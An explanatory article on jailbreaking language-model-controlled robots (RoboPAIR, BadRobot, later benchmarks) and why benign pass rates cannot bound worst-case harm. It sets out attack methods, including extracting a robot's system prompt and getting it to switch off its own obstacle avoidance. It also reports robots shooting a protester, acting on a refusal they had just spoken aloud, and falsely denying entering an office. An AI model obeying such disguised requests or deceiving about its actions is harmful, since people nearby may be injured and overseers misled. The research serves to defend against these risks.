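# Jailbreak attacks on language-model-controlled robots and the meaning of benign pass rates

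## How a language model controls a robot, and what a jailbreak is

In a language-model-controlled robot, a language model takes instructions in ordinary words and chooses the robot's actions, plans them or writes them as code. The model is usually the same kind of program that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It has learned from very large amounts of text, and lately images too, to produce a fitting continuation of whatever it receives. Most robots still repeat narrow sequences that someone programmed in advance or that an operator steers from a distance, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), a Google DeepMind announcement.

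Unlike an older welding arm, a robot controlled by a language model takes instructions in ordinary words. It will attempt most tasks that someone can describe and its body allows, and some people may ask it to cause harm. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) used an automated attack, RoboPAIR, to show that rewording a harmful instruction could get such robots to act on it even when they refuse the plain version.

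### From words to movement

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put the mug from the table into the sink. If the request is spoken, speech recognition software turns it into text. The robot's software places that text below a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer wrote and the user normally never sees. A robot's system prompt typically describes the machine and its job, sets rules, and lists the functions the model may call, such as going to a named place, taking a picture, or opening or closing the gripper. Programmers call this list an application programming interface, or API.

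The model answers with a plan or a short program, such as "go to the table, find the mug, grasp it, go to the sink, let go." *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security research, calls the part that does this the planning module. The survey places two modules after it, a translation module that converts the plan into function calls, scripts or motor commands, and an execution module that consists of the motors and grippers.

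A low-level controller turns a call like "go to the table" into motion. In many designs, the controller is conventional software that calculates wheel speeds or joint angles many times a second and has no information about why the robot is going to the table. One of the robots that Robey and colleagues attacked, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal, worked this way. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the planning and could specify destinations, but it could not control the motors directly. Mapping and control software with no learned parts did the driving.

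After the robot acts, data from its cameras and other sensors goes back to the model, which revises its plan. If the mug slipped, the robot tries again. Huang and colleagues regard this loop as critical for coping with untidy real rooms, and they are surely right, but it also means that the model takes in far more than the user's sentence. Labels, signs, overheard speech and text on a screen can all become part of the same input.

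The function list limits what text can make the robot do. If the model calls a function that the robot does not have, the call produces an error message and the robot stays still. This limit still leaves room for harm, because a robot can knock a person down using a function as ordinary as "walk forward".

### Planners, vision-language-action models, and what they can do in late 2026

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without a programmer's list of functions. As a result, there may be no written plan for a person or a checking program to read before the robot moves.

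Many humanoid robots combine a planner with a VLA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The planner is a reasoning model that passes its plan to the VLA, which turns it into low-level commands. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models are planners of this kind. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a planner that can search Google and call a VLA or developer-defined functions. Its successor from July 2026, ER 2, also coordinates several robots (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

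The newest VLA in the family is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced on November 10 as the company's most capable. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order needed on the line, with a success rate of 96%. The ER planner tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. These details come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The 96% is hard to interpret because, according to the report, Google disclosed neither the number of attempts nor how long the task took.

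General-purpose language models have become good enough to control robots directly, although they weren't built for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers ten household and light industrial tasks on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each task for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time on the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor, but no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

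Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports similar results across a wider set of benchmarks. General language models now rank first and second in the company's index, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. However, robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

It has therefore become hard to distinguish planners from VLAs. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in both roles on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests when it steered the arms from camera images, but only 25% of the time on the easier test when it had to choose from a short menu of ready-made motions. A developer who wants performance therefore has a reason to drop the menu, but doing so removes a convenient place to restrict what the robot can do.

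### Refusal training

After its initial training on text, a language model is about as likely to continue a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a soup recipe. Developers therefore train it further. People or other models rate its answers, and the training shifts the model towards answers that rate well. Refusals rate well when the request is harmful. Robey and colleagues count these alignment methods among the core components of the most trustworthy commercial models.

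The method suits a chatbot because a chatbot's harm lies in its text. A rater can tell that a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous without knowing where the reader is. A robot's instruction carries less information about whether it is dangerous. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

Language models that control robots do not reliably refuse even openly hazardous requests. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and received plain requests to carry out five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other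 280 trials produced only two refusals. A trial without a refusal did not necessarily end in injury, because robot arms fail at dangerous tasks just as they fail at harmless ones.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a related gap in Anthropic's Claude models. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in written versions of six everyday situations. They did much worse when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations, often because they failed to understand what was around them. Good conduct in text depends on the text containing the relevant facts, but a model working from a camera image has to identify those facts itself.

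### Jailbreaks, and three things that resemble them

A jailbreak is an instruction worded so that a model does something harmful that it refuses when asked plainly. In Robey and colleagues' running example, someone tells a robot to deliver a bomb. The robot refuses the plain request but complies when the attacker rewords it. The RoboHarm trials involved no jailbreak, because nobody disguised the requests.

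Jailbreaks began with chatbots, where the attacker only needs the model to produce forbidden text. On a robot, the text must also work as commands. Huang and colleagues note that older chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots because the plans they produce contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. These failures protect people as long as attackers keep using jailbreaks made for chatbots.

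Developers have started to test for jailbreaks. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test with hundreds of harmful prompts that look like normal requests. DeepMind's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, while the ER 2 planner resisted 82%. 凤凰网 pointed out that the higher score is not for the newly released vision-language-action model (VLA).

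Prompt injection is text or speech that reaches the model through its surroundings or data and that the model obeys as if an authorised person had said it. For example, a thief might post a notice by a front door asking couriers to leave all parcels behind the building, and a delivery robot might read it through its camera and comply. The request sounds harmless, so the thief doesn't need to overcome a refusal. Huang and colleagues distinguish injection from jailbreaking and from backdoors, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that an ordinary-looking phrase or object later triggers harmful behaviour. An attacker could combine these methods, for instance by printing a jailbreak on the notice.

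An ordinary malfunction involves no attacker. A motor may stick, a camera may misread a glass door, or the model may misjudge the scene. For example, in simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the small Claude model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the experiments to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in homes.

Malfunctions can be serious even without an attacker. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun, and told them only to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The robot was not broken and no user had asked for violence, so the fault lay in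 the model's choice of action. Such cases belong with malfunctions here because the person giving the instruction wanted an ordinary job done.

In conventional hacking, the intruder bypasses the conversation with the model by stealing a password, exploiting a flaw in the robot's network software, or tampering with sensor data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes HitM, an attack on vision systems that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. The robot's model could then reason correctly from false images of the room. Encryption and software patches help against these attacks but do little against a jailbreak, which arrives through the microphone like any other request.

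### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is a check, separate from the language model, that can block or change a robot's instructions, plans or actions. Refusal is part of the model's own behaviour, so a successful jailbreak removes it, but a guardrail may still work when the model fails.

A guardrail can check the instruction before planning and reject, for example, a request to hit someone. This check is fast and takes little compute, but it uses only the words of the instruction, so "move forward" will always pass. A guardrail that checks the plan has more information. A second language model or a set of formal rules can go through the steps and stop a plan to carry a knife to a cot. However, the plan describes the room as it was a moment ago, and someone may have walked in since.

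A guardrail on each action runs while the robot moves. It might cap speed or force, or stop the wheels when something comes within half a metre. Rewording a request can't change these limits, because the guardrail doesn't take words as input. But it also doesn't account for the purpose of an action, so a robot can set a cup of bleach in front of a child while staying within its force limit.

Huang and colleagues list defences across this range, from oversight by several models to formal specifications and enforcement during operation. They also include prompt hardening, in which the developer strengthens the system prompt against attack. This may help, but it still relies on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, so it is not a guardrail in the sense used here. For a robot that runs on a VLA alone, the middle position may not exist, because there is no written plan to check.

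### Simulator tests

Much of the evidence on these robots comes from simulators, which replace the robot and its surroundings with a computer model. Software draws what the camera would show, the language model responds, and a physics program calculates where the limbs and objects end up. Then the cycle repeats.

In a simulator, researchers can give a dangerous instruction hundreds of times with nobody in the room, start each run from the same conditions, and measure the result exactly. In the coffee-making task from Artificial Analysis, a run succeeds only if at least 150 ml of water goes through the dripper and no more than 5% spills, which is easy to score in software but would be tedious to measure in a kitchen. Simulations are less realistic than physical tests, since simulated bystanders may not step back and simulated grippers do not wear out. A harmful outcome in a simulator is good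 evidence that the model will issue the commands, but it doesn't show whether a physical robot would carry them out. The real rate of harm could be lower because hardware fails, or higher because real rooms contain hazards that nobody modelled.

Most tests of whether a robot is useful, in simulation or in the real world, assume a cooperative user, such as someone who wants a mug put in the sink. Testers can use them to report a benign pass rate, the share of cooperative instructions that end without a harmful outcome. For a good robot, that share may be close to 100%. But the robot will also hear from visitors, bored teenagers, thieves and people with a grudge. What can we conclude from a high benign pass rate about a robot that anyone can talk to?

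## The 2024 experiments that made robots act on harmful instructions

The evidence about hostile users begins with two studies from 2024. In July, *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented three ways to get a robot arm's language model to output harmful actions. In October, Robey and colleagues published RoboPAIR, an attack they tested on a driving model, a wheeled robot and a robot dog. Jailbreaks made for chatbots often fail on robots, so both teams built attacks that fail much less often.

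### PAIR, and why it struggled with robots

RoboPAIR grew out of PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method for jailbreaking chatbots that Chao and colleagues published in 2023. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt meant to make the target model produce a particular piece of harmful text. A judge model then rates the target's answer from 1 for harmless to 10 for a full jailbreak. The attacker uses its earlier prompt, the answer and the rating to revise the prompt, and the process repeats until a rating reaches a chosen threshold or the rounds run out. The method needs no access to the target's inner workings, and researchers have used it to stress test models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

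Robey and colleagues found two problems with using PAIR against robots. Its prompts tended to ask for information, such as a tutorial or a story about a bomb, and answering them doesn't make a robot move. When a prompt did produce code, the code often didn't suit the robot or its surroundings. It might ignore an obstacle, or call a bomb-detonating function that the robot's software doesn't have.

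### The RoboPAIR loop

RoboPAIR keeps PAIR's loop and adds a fourth model, the syntax checker, which rates whether the robot could run the target's answer. It also gives the attacker and the judge robot-specific instructions. The attacker receives the robot's function list and some examples of harmful actions, and the judge must consider any generated code in its rating.

In each round, the attacker writes a prompt and the target, the language model that controls the robot, answers it. The judge rates how harmful the answer is. The syntax checker rates the answer from 1 to 10, where 10 means that every function in it exists on the robot. If both ratings reach their thresholds, the algorithm stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise, it adds the prompt, the answer and both ratings to the attacker's record of the conversation and starts a new round.

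In the experiments, GPT-4 served as attacker, judge and checker. The researchers set both thresholds at the maximum of 10 and allowed ten rounds. If no prompt reached the thresholds, they used the one with the highest rating. Two human experts also evaluated every jailbreak, so the results don't rest only on GPT-4's ratings.

RoboPAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences that often present the harmful task as part of a film or a game. An attacker can read them aloud to a robot that takes only spoken commands, which would not be possible with the strings of odd characters used in some chatbot attacks.

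### Dolphins, the Jackal and the Go2

Robey and colleagues chose seven harmful actions for each system and tried each action five times with each method, for 35 trials per method. They began with direct requests, then put the same requests into a template they had written by hand to get around refusals, and then used prompts from PAIR and RoboPAIR. Another method used commands that look harmless on their own.

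| Successful trials out of 35 | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Hand-written template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Dolphins is an open-source model from NVIDIA that takes a short driving video and some text and plans what the car should do. The researchers used seven clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving footage. They asked Dolphins to hit a bus, a barrier or pedestrians on a crossing, drive off a bridge, drive into a construction zone, or ignore a stop sign or a red light. No car moved in these tests, and a trial counted as a success if the plan would have been dangerous for a car to follow. All five successes with direct requests came from the stop sign, which Dolphins agreed to ignore every time. RoboPAIR's first prompt was usually enough, so its robot-specific instructions probably contributed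 more to the attack's success here than its repeated refinement of prompts.

The Jackal's GPT-4o planner received a partial map of its surroundings, and the attacker typed instructions to it. The seven actions were to find the most harmful place for a bomb, block an emergency exit during a fire, look for weapons, knock warehouse shelves onto a person, enter a forbidden zone, spy on people from hiding, and run into someone. The only direct request that worked was to block the emergency exit. The template worked every time on every action except spying, where it always failed. PAIR succeeded in five of 35 attempts, and those five were all of its attempts at spying. An attack's average success rate across actions can therefore be a poor predictor of its success on any one action.

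Some of the Jackal's harmful acts consisted of gathering information. In Robey and colleagues' bomb example, the robot inspected an area where people were sitting and named a person there as the best target. When the researchers asked the jailbroken Jackal to find weapons, it also explained, without being asked, how someone could use desks and chairs to bludgeon people.

The third system, the Unitree Go2, is a consumer robot dog that costs as little as $3,500, according to Robey's *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*. Its preinstalled voice assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the researchers could reach it only by speaking to it. They had no function list for the attacker model, so they first got the robot to recite its system prompt. The prompt, which was in Chinese, listed 24 Python functions for actions such as walking, sitting down and taking a picture.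 It also included the rule that executing commands correctly "has absolute priority", which probably made the model less likely to refuse.

The researchers used the system prompt to make a copy of the Go2's assistant on OpenAI's servers, ran PAIR and RoboPAIR against the copy, and read the resulting prompts to the real robot. The harmful actions were the same as for the Jackal, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot physically performed the action. For the bomb task, this meant walking forward one metre and sitting down. Because Unitree doesn't disclose which version of GPT the robot uses, the researchers repeated the search on a copy that used GPT-4. RoboPAIR again succeeded in all 35 trials, while PAIR's successes fell from 17 to 13.

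The researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into anything in its path. They did this without RoboPAIR, by handwriting a few lines of code that used the robot's own functions and placing them inside the template. Unitree had let the language model call the function that turns obstacle avoidance on and off, so a spoken instruction was enough to disable the safeguard.

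RoboPAIR's perfect scores are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 90%, even if all 35 trials on each system are treated as independent. The trials were not independent, because they repeated each of seven actions five times, and results on seven actions are weak evidence about others. The search algorithm was also mostly unnecessary for these three robots. RoboPAIR beat PAIR by a wide margin, but a fixed template worked in 30 to 33 of the trials on each system without any search. Robey and colleagues themselves ask whether automated attacks like theirs are needed.

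### BadRobot's three attacks

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only talk to the robot, like any user, so their attacks use prepared wording and don't search for a better prompt. They wrote 277 requests for harmful robot actions in seven categories: physical harm, privacy violations, pornography, fraud, illegal activity, hateful conduct and sabotage. The requests range from blunt ones, such as attacking a person with the robot's arm, to less obvious ones, such as leaving scissors where they will fall on someone's foot.

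They first tried 100 chatbot jailbreaks from online forums and other public sources. With GPT-4-turbo in control, about 25% of direct requests led to harmful actions. Every type of chatbot jailbreak did worse than the direct requests, and one type worked only 1% of the time. Many of these prompts tell the model to play another character or answer in a special format. When the model did so, it tended to drop its role as a robot and stop issuing commands. Robey and colleagues' template did not have this problem, perhaps because they designed it for robots.

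Zhang and colleagues' first attack, the contextual jailbreak, places the request in an invented setting or role in which the model is still a robot and still issues commands. Their second attack, safety misalignment, adds a demand about the output's format, so that the model fills in the command even if its spoken reply includes an objection. The third, conceptual deception, uses GPT-4 to rewrite the request in calm, everyday words that describe the same physical movement.

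The table shows how often each of these led to a harmful action, averaged over the seven categories.

| Model | Direct request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |

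Every attack succeeded more often than direct requests on every model. Zhang and colleagues report average increases of 194% to 216%, but this seems to be an error. In their own figures, the attacks succeeded about 1.9 to 2.2 times as often as direct requests, an increase of roughly 90% to 120%.

GPT-4o resisted the attacks better than the other OpenAI models, especially when the attack relied on a fictional setting. Zhang and colleagues think this is because OpenAI keeps patching its models against such prompts. Each of the three attacks still worked on GPT-4o more than 70% of the time when the request was for physical harm.

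The averages for direct requests also combine very different compliance rates. GPT-4-turbo complied with 1% of direct requests for pornography and 79% of those for sabotage, such as hiding someone's key where nobody can find it. A user barely needs a jailbreak for this kind of sabotage, and the request would sound like an ordinary chore if the user left out the reason.

### Refusing in words and complying in action

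The robot arm in *BadRobot* shows how a robot can refuse an instruction aloud while still acting on it. Its language model answers every instruction with a structured record that has one field for a sentence the robot speaks and another for the list of functions the arm runs. In an example from GPT-3.5-turbo, the user plainly asks the robot to attack a person with a knife. The model puts an apology in the speech field and a command to move the knife to the person in the function field.

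The software that drives the arm reads only the function field, so the apology does not stop the arm. A bystander would hear the robot decline while the arm started to move, and a tester who scored only the spoken replies would record a refusal. This example involved no jailbreak, so the same fault may explain why some direct requests succeeded. The safety misalignment attack, which was the most effective of the three against GPT-4o, makes this fault more common.

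Zhang and colleagues attribute the split to how developers train models to refuse. The training material contains far more ordinary language than code, so a model may detect harm in a sentence but miss the same harm in a function call. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly. The system prompt may also have contributed. It allowed the model to put a task outside the function list into a generic action with a description in words, so a model could "comply" with a request the arm couldn't carry out. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as rates of harmful output, some of which would have had no effect on a real arm.

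The team also tried two defences on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. The first checks whether the spoken reply matches the commands in meaning. It cut the success rate of safety misalignment from 36% to 21%, but that of conceptual deception only from 60% to 58%. Under conceptual deception the model agrees in words as well, so there is no mismatch to find. The second defence was extra training on experience from a simulated household, meant to teach the model more about the consequences of actions. The success rate of conceptual deception fell to 49%, but that of the contextual jailbreak rose from 40% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra training undid some of the model's earlier safety training.

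### Simulated systems and real arms

Zhang and colleagues next attacked four published systems from other research groups. In Code as Policies, a language model writes Python code that controls an arm at a table. They put objects labelled "person" and "knife" on the simulated table, and their attacks succeeded 60 percentage points more often than direct requests. This figure is based on only ten requests according to the main text, or four according to the appendix. VoxPoser, which also controls a simulated arm, carried out requests such as turning off the lights to help a thief.

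Success rates were also high on ProgPrompt, which plans household chores. The eight requests tested on it included heating a phone in a microwave and letting a tap overflow. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system didn't reject the request and made some attempt to carry it out.

Visual Programming, the fourth system, held up better. Zhang and colleagues think the system as a whole was harder to mislead because it splits each job among separate components that check their own part. Visual Programming edits and labels images and isn't a robot, but this design may be useful to people who build robots.

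The team also tested the attacks on two physical arms, a UR3e from Universal Robots and a smaller myCobot 280 from Elephant Robotics. Speech recognition passed spoken instructions to GPT-4-turbo. The researchers tried each attack on 35 requests, five from each of the seven categories. The arms carried out the harmful instruction in 68.57% of trials on average (about 24 of 35), compared with 22.85% (about 8 of 35) for direct requests. The three attacks had averaged 71% on the same model without an arm, so they worked almost as often on hardware.

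### Claims to be first, and the authors' own limits

Zhang and colleagues claim the first jailbreak aimed at robotic manipulation (handling objects with an arm) and the first successful jailbreak of a real-world robotic system. Robey and colleagues claim the first algorithm designed to jailbreak robots controlled by language models and the first successful jailbreak of a deployed commercial robot. They also believe they were the first to extract a robot's system prompt.

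These claims are mostly compatible. The arms in *BadRobot* were commercial products, but the researchers had connected them to a language model themselves, whereas Unitree sold the Go2 with one built in. Robey and colleagues' broader claim that their results reveal "for the first time" that the risks of jailbroken models extend far beyond text is harder to accept, because *BadRobot* had appeared three months earlier. Among later surveys, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) credits *BadRobot* with the first systematic attack paradigm of its kind, and Huang and colleagues more cautiously place it among the first investigations of the problem.

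Before publication, Robey and colleagues sent a draft to leading AI companies and to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree. Zhang and colleagues also informed the manufacturers and AI developers concerned.

Both teams described the immediate danger as limited. Robey and colleagues note that an attacker needed physical access to the Jackal and the Go2. They also say that none of their three systems had the situational awareness or reasoning to carry out harmful actions without targeted prompts and a suitable setting, and they saw no truly catastrophic risk yet. Zhang and colleagues list similar conditions for their arms, including a lack of basic safety monitoring and a suitable scene, such as one with a weapon already within reach.

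These reassurances are less convincing now. Language models in late 2026 plan and control robots far better than GPT-3.5 did, so a robot needs less help to do something complicated. The need for physical access may also be a weaker barrier than it seemed. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a security study of the Go2, found that Unitree's phone app forwards certain requests to the robot without additional authentication. It also found that the robot's conversation system applied its safety rules inconsistently across languages.

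### Repeats on newer models

None of the models in the two studies is current. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o with its GPT-5 and GPT-6 series, and small open models such as LLaVA-1.5 are far less capable than today's. Other teams have rerun the attacks, but on older models or without a physical robot. Nobody appears to have tried RoboPAIR or *BadRobot*'s attacks on a real robot that runs one of the leading models of late 2026.

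The most recent robot model in these reruns is Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google planner that preceded ER 2. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed it an image and an instruction and let it answer only "okay" or "deny". It denied 88% of harmful instructions when they were stated plainly. RoboPAIR got it to accept between 17% and 81% of them, depending on the image collection, and conceptual deception between 29% and 99%. Safety misalignment never got it to accept more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of progress, because the attack exploits mismatches between a model's verbal reply and the commands it issues, and a model that can give only a one-word verdict can't produce such a mismatch.

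*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further and checked whether the harm happened, using 300 unsafe instructions in a simulated household. With GPT-4o in control and no guardrail, RoboPAIR caused the harmful outcome in about 50% of episodes and *BadRobot*'s attacks in 32% to 55%. GPT-4o had failed all 35 RoboPAIR trials on the Jackal. The lower figure here doesn't mean that it had become safer, because the tasks were different and far more numerous, and a harmful plan no longer counted if the simulated robot failed to carry it out. Trends were largely similar for DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer open model. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) also uses *BadRobot*'s attacks as a point of comparison, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that age.

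Results from chatbots suggest that RoboPAIR would be less effective against some newer models. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests, includes the original PAIR attack and scores models' resistance to it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scores 5 and Gemini 3 scores 20, but GPT-5 scores 75, Claude-4.5 scores 96 and the open model Qwen3.5-27B scores 99. Nearly all the recent models in the comparison also score above 90 against two sets of non-adaptive attacks. The hand-written templates that worked in 2024 might therefore fail on these models, and attackers would have more need of a method that adapts to each refusal.

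But models that resist harmful requests in chat may not resist them when controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the RoboHarm test, tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on dangerous instructions with little or no attempt to trick them. The models refused 73% of the requests in text and 19% when they steered a simulated arm from camera images. Six of them refused 18% of 612 comparable trials with a real arm. Most of the tasks sounded mundane and were dangerous only because of the objects on the table, so these rates aren't comparable with those for the openly harmful requests in the 2024 experiments.

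One result does resemble the apologising arm in *BadRobot*. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a list of the objects on the table and asked in text for an action that meant stabbing a baby doll, and the model refused every time. When they gave it the same list and control of the simulated arm, it attempted the stabbing in every trial.

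## What a benign pass rate measures

A benign pass rate is the share of instructions on which a robot causes no harmful outcome, whether or not it finishes the task, in a test where every instruction is cooperative. An instruction is cooperative if the person giving it wants an ordinary task done and wants no harm. The experiments of 2024 and their successors instead gave robots instructions that would cause harm if the robot followed them.

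Suppose a tester writes 1,000 instructions that a household might give, runs each one once, and finds that four end in harm. The benign pass rate is 99.6%, and the benign harm rate is the remaining 0.4%. More generally, if h₁ is the probability of harm on one instruction, h₂ on the next, and so on, the benign harm rate H over n instructions is their average:

H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

This average depends on which instructions the tester chose. A robot will score better on requests to fetch towels than on requests to carry hot oil. The tester also has to decide what counts as harm (does a scratched table?), which rooms to use, and whether to give more weight to a task that people request ten times a day than to one they request once a year. Bhamidipaty and colleagues built their six everyday scenarios to bring out failures, so a model would probably have a much lower pass rate on them than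 on a random sample of chores. A buyer can learn very little from the 99.6% figure without a description of the instructions.

### Completion, refusal and resistance

Readers can easily mistake three other rates for the benign pass rate. One is the completion rate on safe tasks, which also uses cooperative instructions but counts finished tasks rather than runs without harm. In the simulated household of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o without a guardrail completed 64.77% of 300 safe tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 61.87%. In the remaining tasks, the robot may have stood idle or broken a plate, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. A robot that never moves would have a perfect benign pass rate without completing any tasks, and a robot that scalds a cat while delivering soup can still complete the delivery.

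The refusal rate for direct requests measures how often a model refuses harmful instructions that are stated openly. Refusing is the right response to those instructions, whereas a robot that refuses a cooperative instruction has only failed to help.

Resistance to attack is the share of attacks that fail, or one minus the attack success rate. It depends on the attack as much as on the robot. Robey and colleagues' Jackal robot resisted most PAIR prompts but no RoboPAIR prompts, so it had no single resistance rate.

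### One planner, three results

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the five researchers behind RoboPAIR, measures three of these rates on one planner, SPINE, which runs on GPT-4o. SPINE receives a map of places and objects and writes a plan using the robot's list of functions. The paper mainly tests a guardrail called RoboGuard, but it also tests SPINE without the guardrail.

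The evaluation used ten safe tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area, and seven harmful actions from the RoboPAIR study, each phrased in ten ways. It ran all 70 harmful requests on simulated maps of a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area, for 210 runs per method.

| Input to the unguarded planner | Result in simulation | Result on a real Jackal |
|---|---|---|
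| Safe tasks | 100% completed | 100% completed |
| Direct harmful requests | 1.3% obeyed | 0% obeyed |
| Requests in a hand-written template | 82.3% obeyed | not tested |
| RoboPAIR prompts | 92.3% obeyed | 100% obeyed |

The tests on the real robot used five phrasings of each harmful action, 35 in all, and ten safe tasks. The planner obeyed more than nine in ten of the harmful orders once RoboPAIR had reworded them, but someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that it is reliable and almost never accepts a harmful order.

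The study does not report a benign pass rate in the strict sense, because Ravichandran and colleagues counted completed tasks and did not separately count harmful side effects. The pass rate was probably close to 100% too, since a robot looking for objects has few opportunities to hurt anyone. But ten tasks are a small sample. If they were drawn at random from everything users might ask, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true completion rate as low as 74%.

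### Why an average cannot bound the worst case

Ravichandran and colleagues describe jailbreaks as a "worst-case" scenario. A benign harm rate is an average, so it can reveal little about the worst case.

Suppose cooperative users give a certain instruction with frequency p, and the robot causes harm with probability h whenever it receives that instruction. The instruction contributes p × h to the benign harm rate H. The contributions of other instructions can't be negative, so h is at most H/p.

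This limit is useful for common instructions. If one instruction in 100 is to put a mug in the sink, and H is 0.01%, the robot causes harm on at most 1% of mug requests. The limit is useless for a RoboPAIR prompt about a film in which a robot carries a bomb. Cooperative users might say those exact words once in a billion instructions, if ever, so the formula gives an upper limit of 100,000 for h. Since no probability can exceed 1, the robot may still obey that prompt every time. An attacker can search for instructions that ordinary users rarely or never give and that nearly always work.

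Suppose two robots, A and B, have the same body and the same skill at housework, and each has carried out 10,000 cooperative instructions without harming anyone. Robot A refuses every order to hurt someone, however it is worded, while Robot B obeys any order. Their records are identical because nobody in the test gave an order on which they would behave differently. A buyer could tell them apart with a single order to push someone down the stairs, but not with another million errands.

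Testing with direct requests would expose robot B, but it would miss a robot that refuses direct requests and obeys disguised ones. The GPT-4o planner behaved almost this way.

A real robot with a perfect benign pass rate may have acquired a general understanding of danger, which might also help it recognize a disguised harmful request. Finding out whether a particular model does this requires testing it with attacks, because benign tests don't include disguised harmful requests.

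### What a benign pass rate does establish

A good benign pass rate is evidence that the robot rarely causes accidents in ordinary use, and more trials make that evidence stronger. If a robot's true harm rate is H, the probability that it causes no harm in n independent trials is (1 − H)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on H of roughly 3/n. After 300 clean trials, a tester can be fairly confident that the harm rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%.

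Even at a harm rate of 0.1%, a household robot that receives 50 instructions a day would cause harm about once every three weeks. The limit holds only if the test instructions resemble what people ask for, and if the robot, its software and its surroundings stay much the same. A thousand repeats of the mug task provide much weaker evidence than a thousand different tasks.

Within those conditions, benign tests find problems that attack tests would miss. In one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. A robot could resist every known jailbreak and still make false denials like these, or drop a pan on someone's foot. Benign tests are also useful for comparing two versions of the same robot, since they should quickly show whether an update has made accidents more common.

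### Kinds of instruction in robot safety tests

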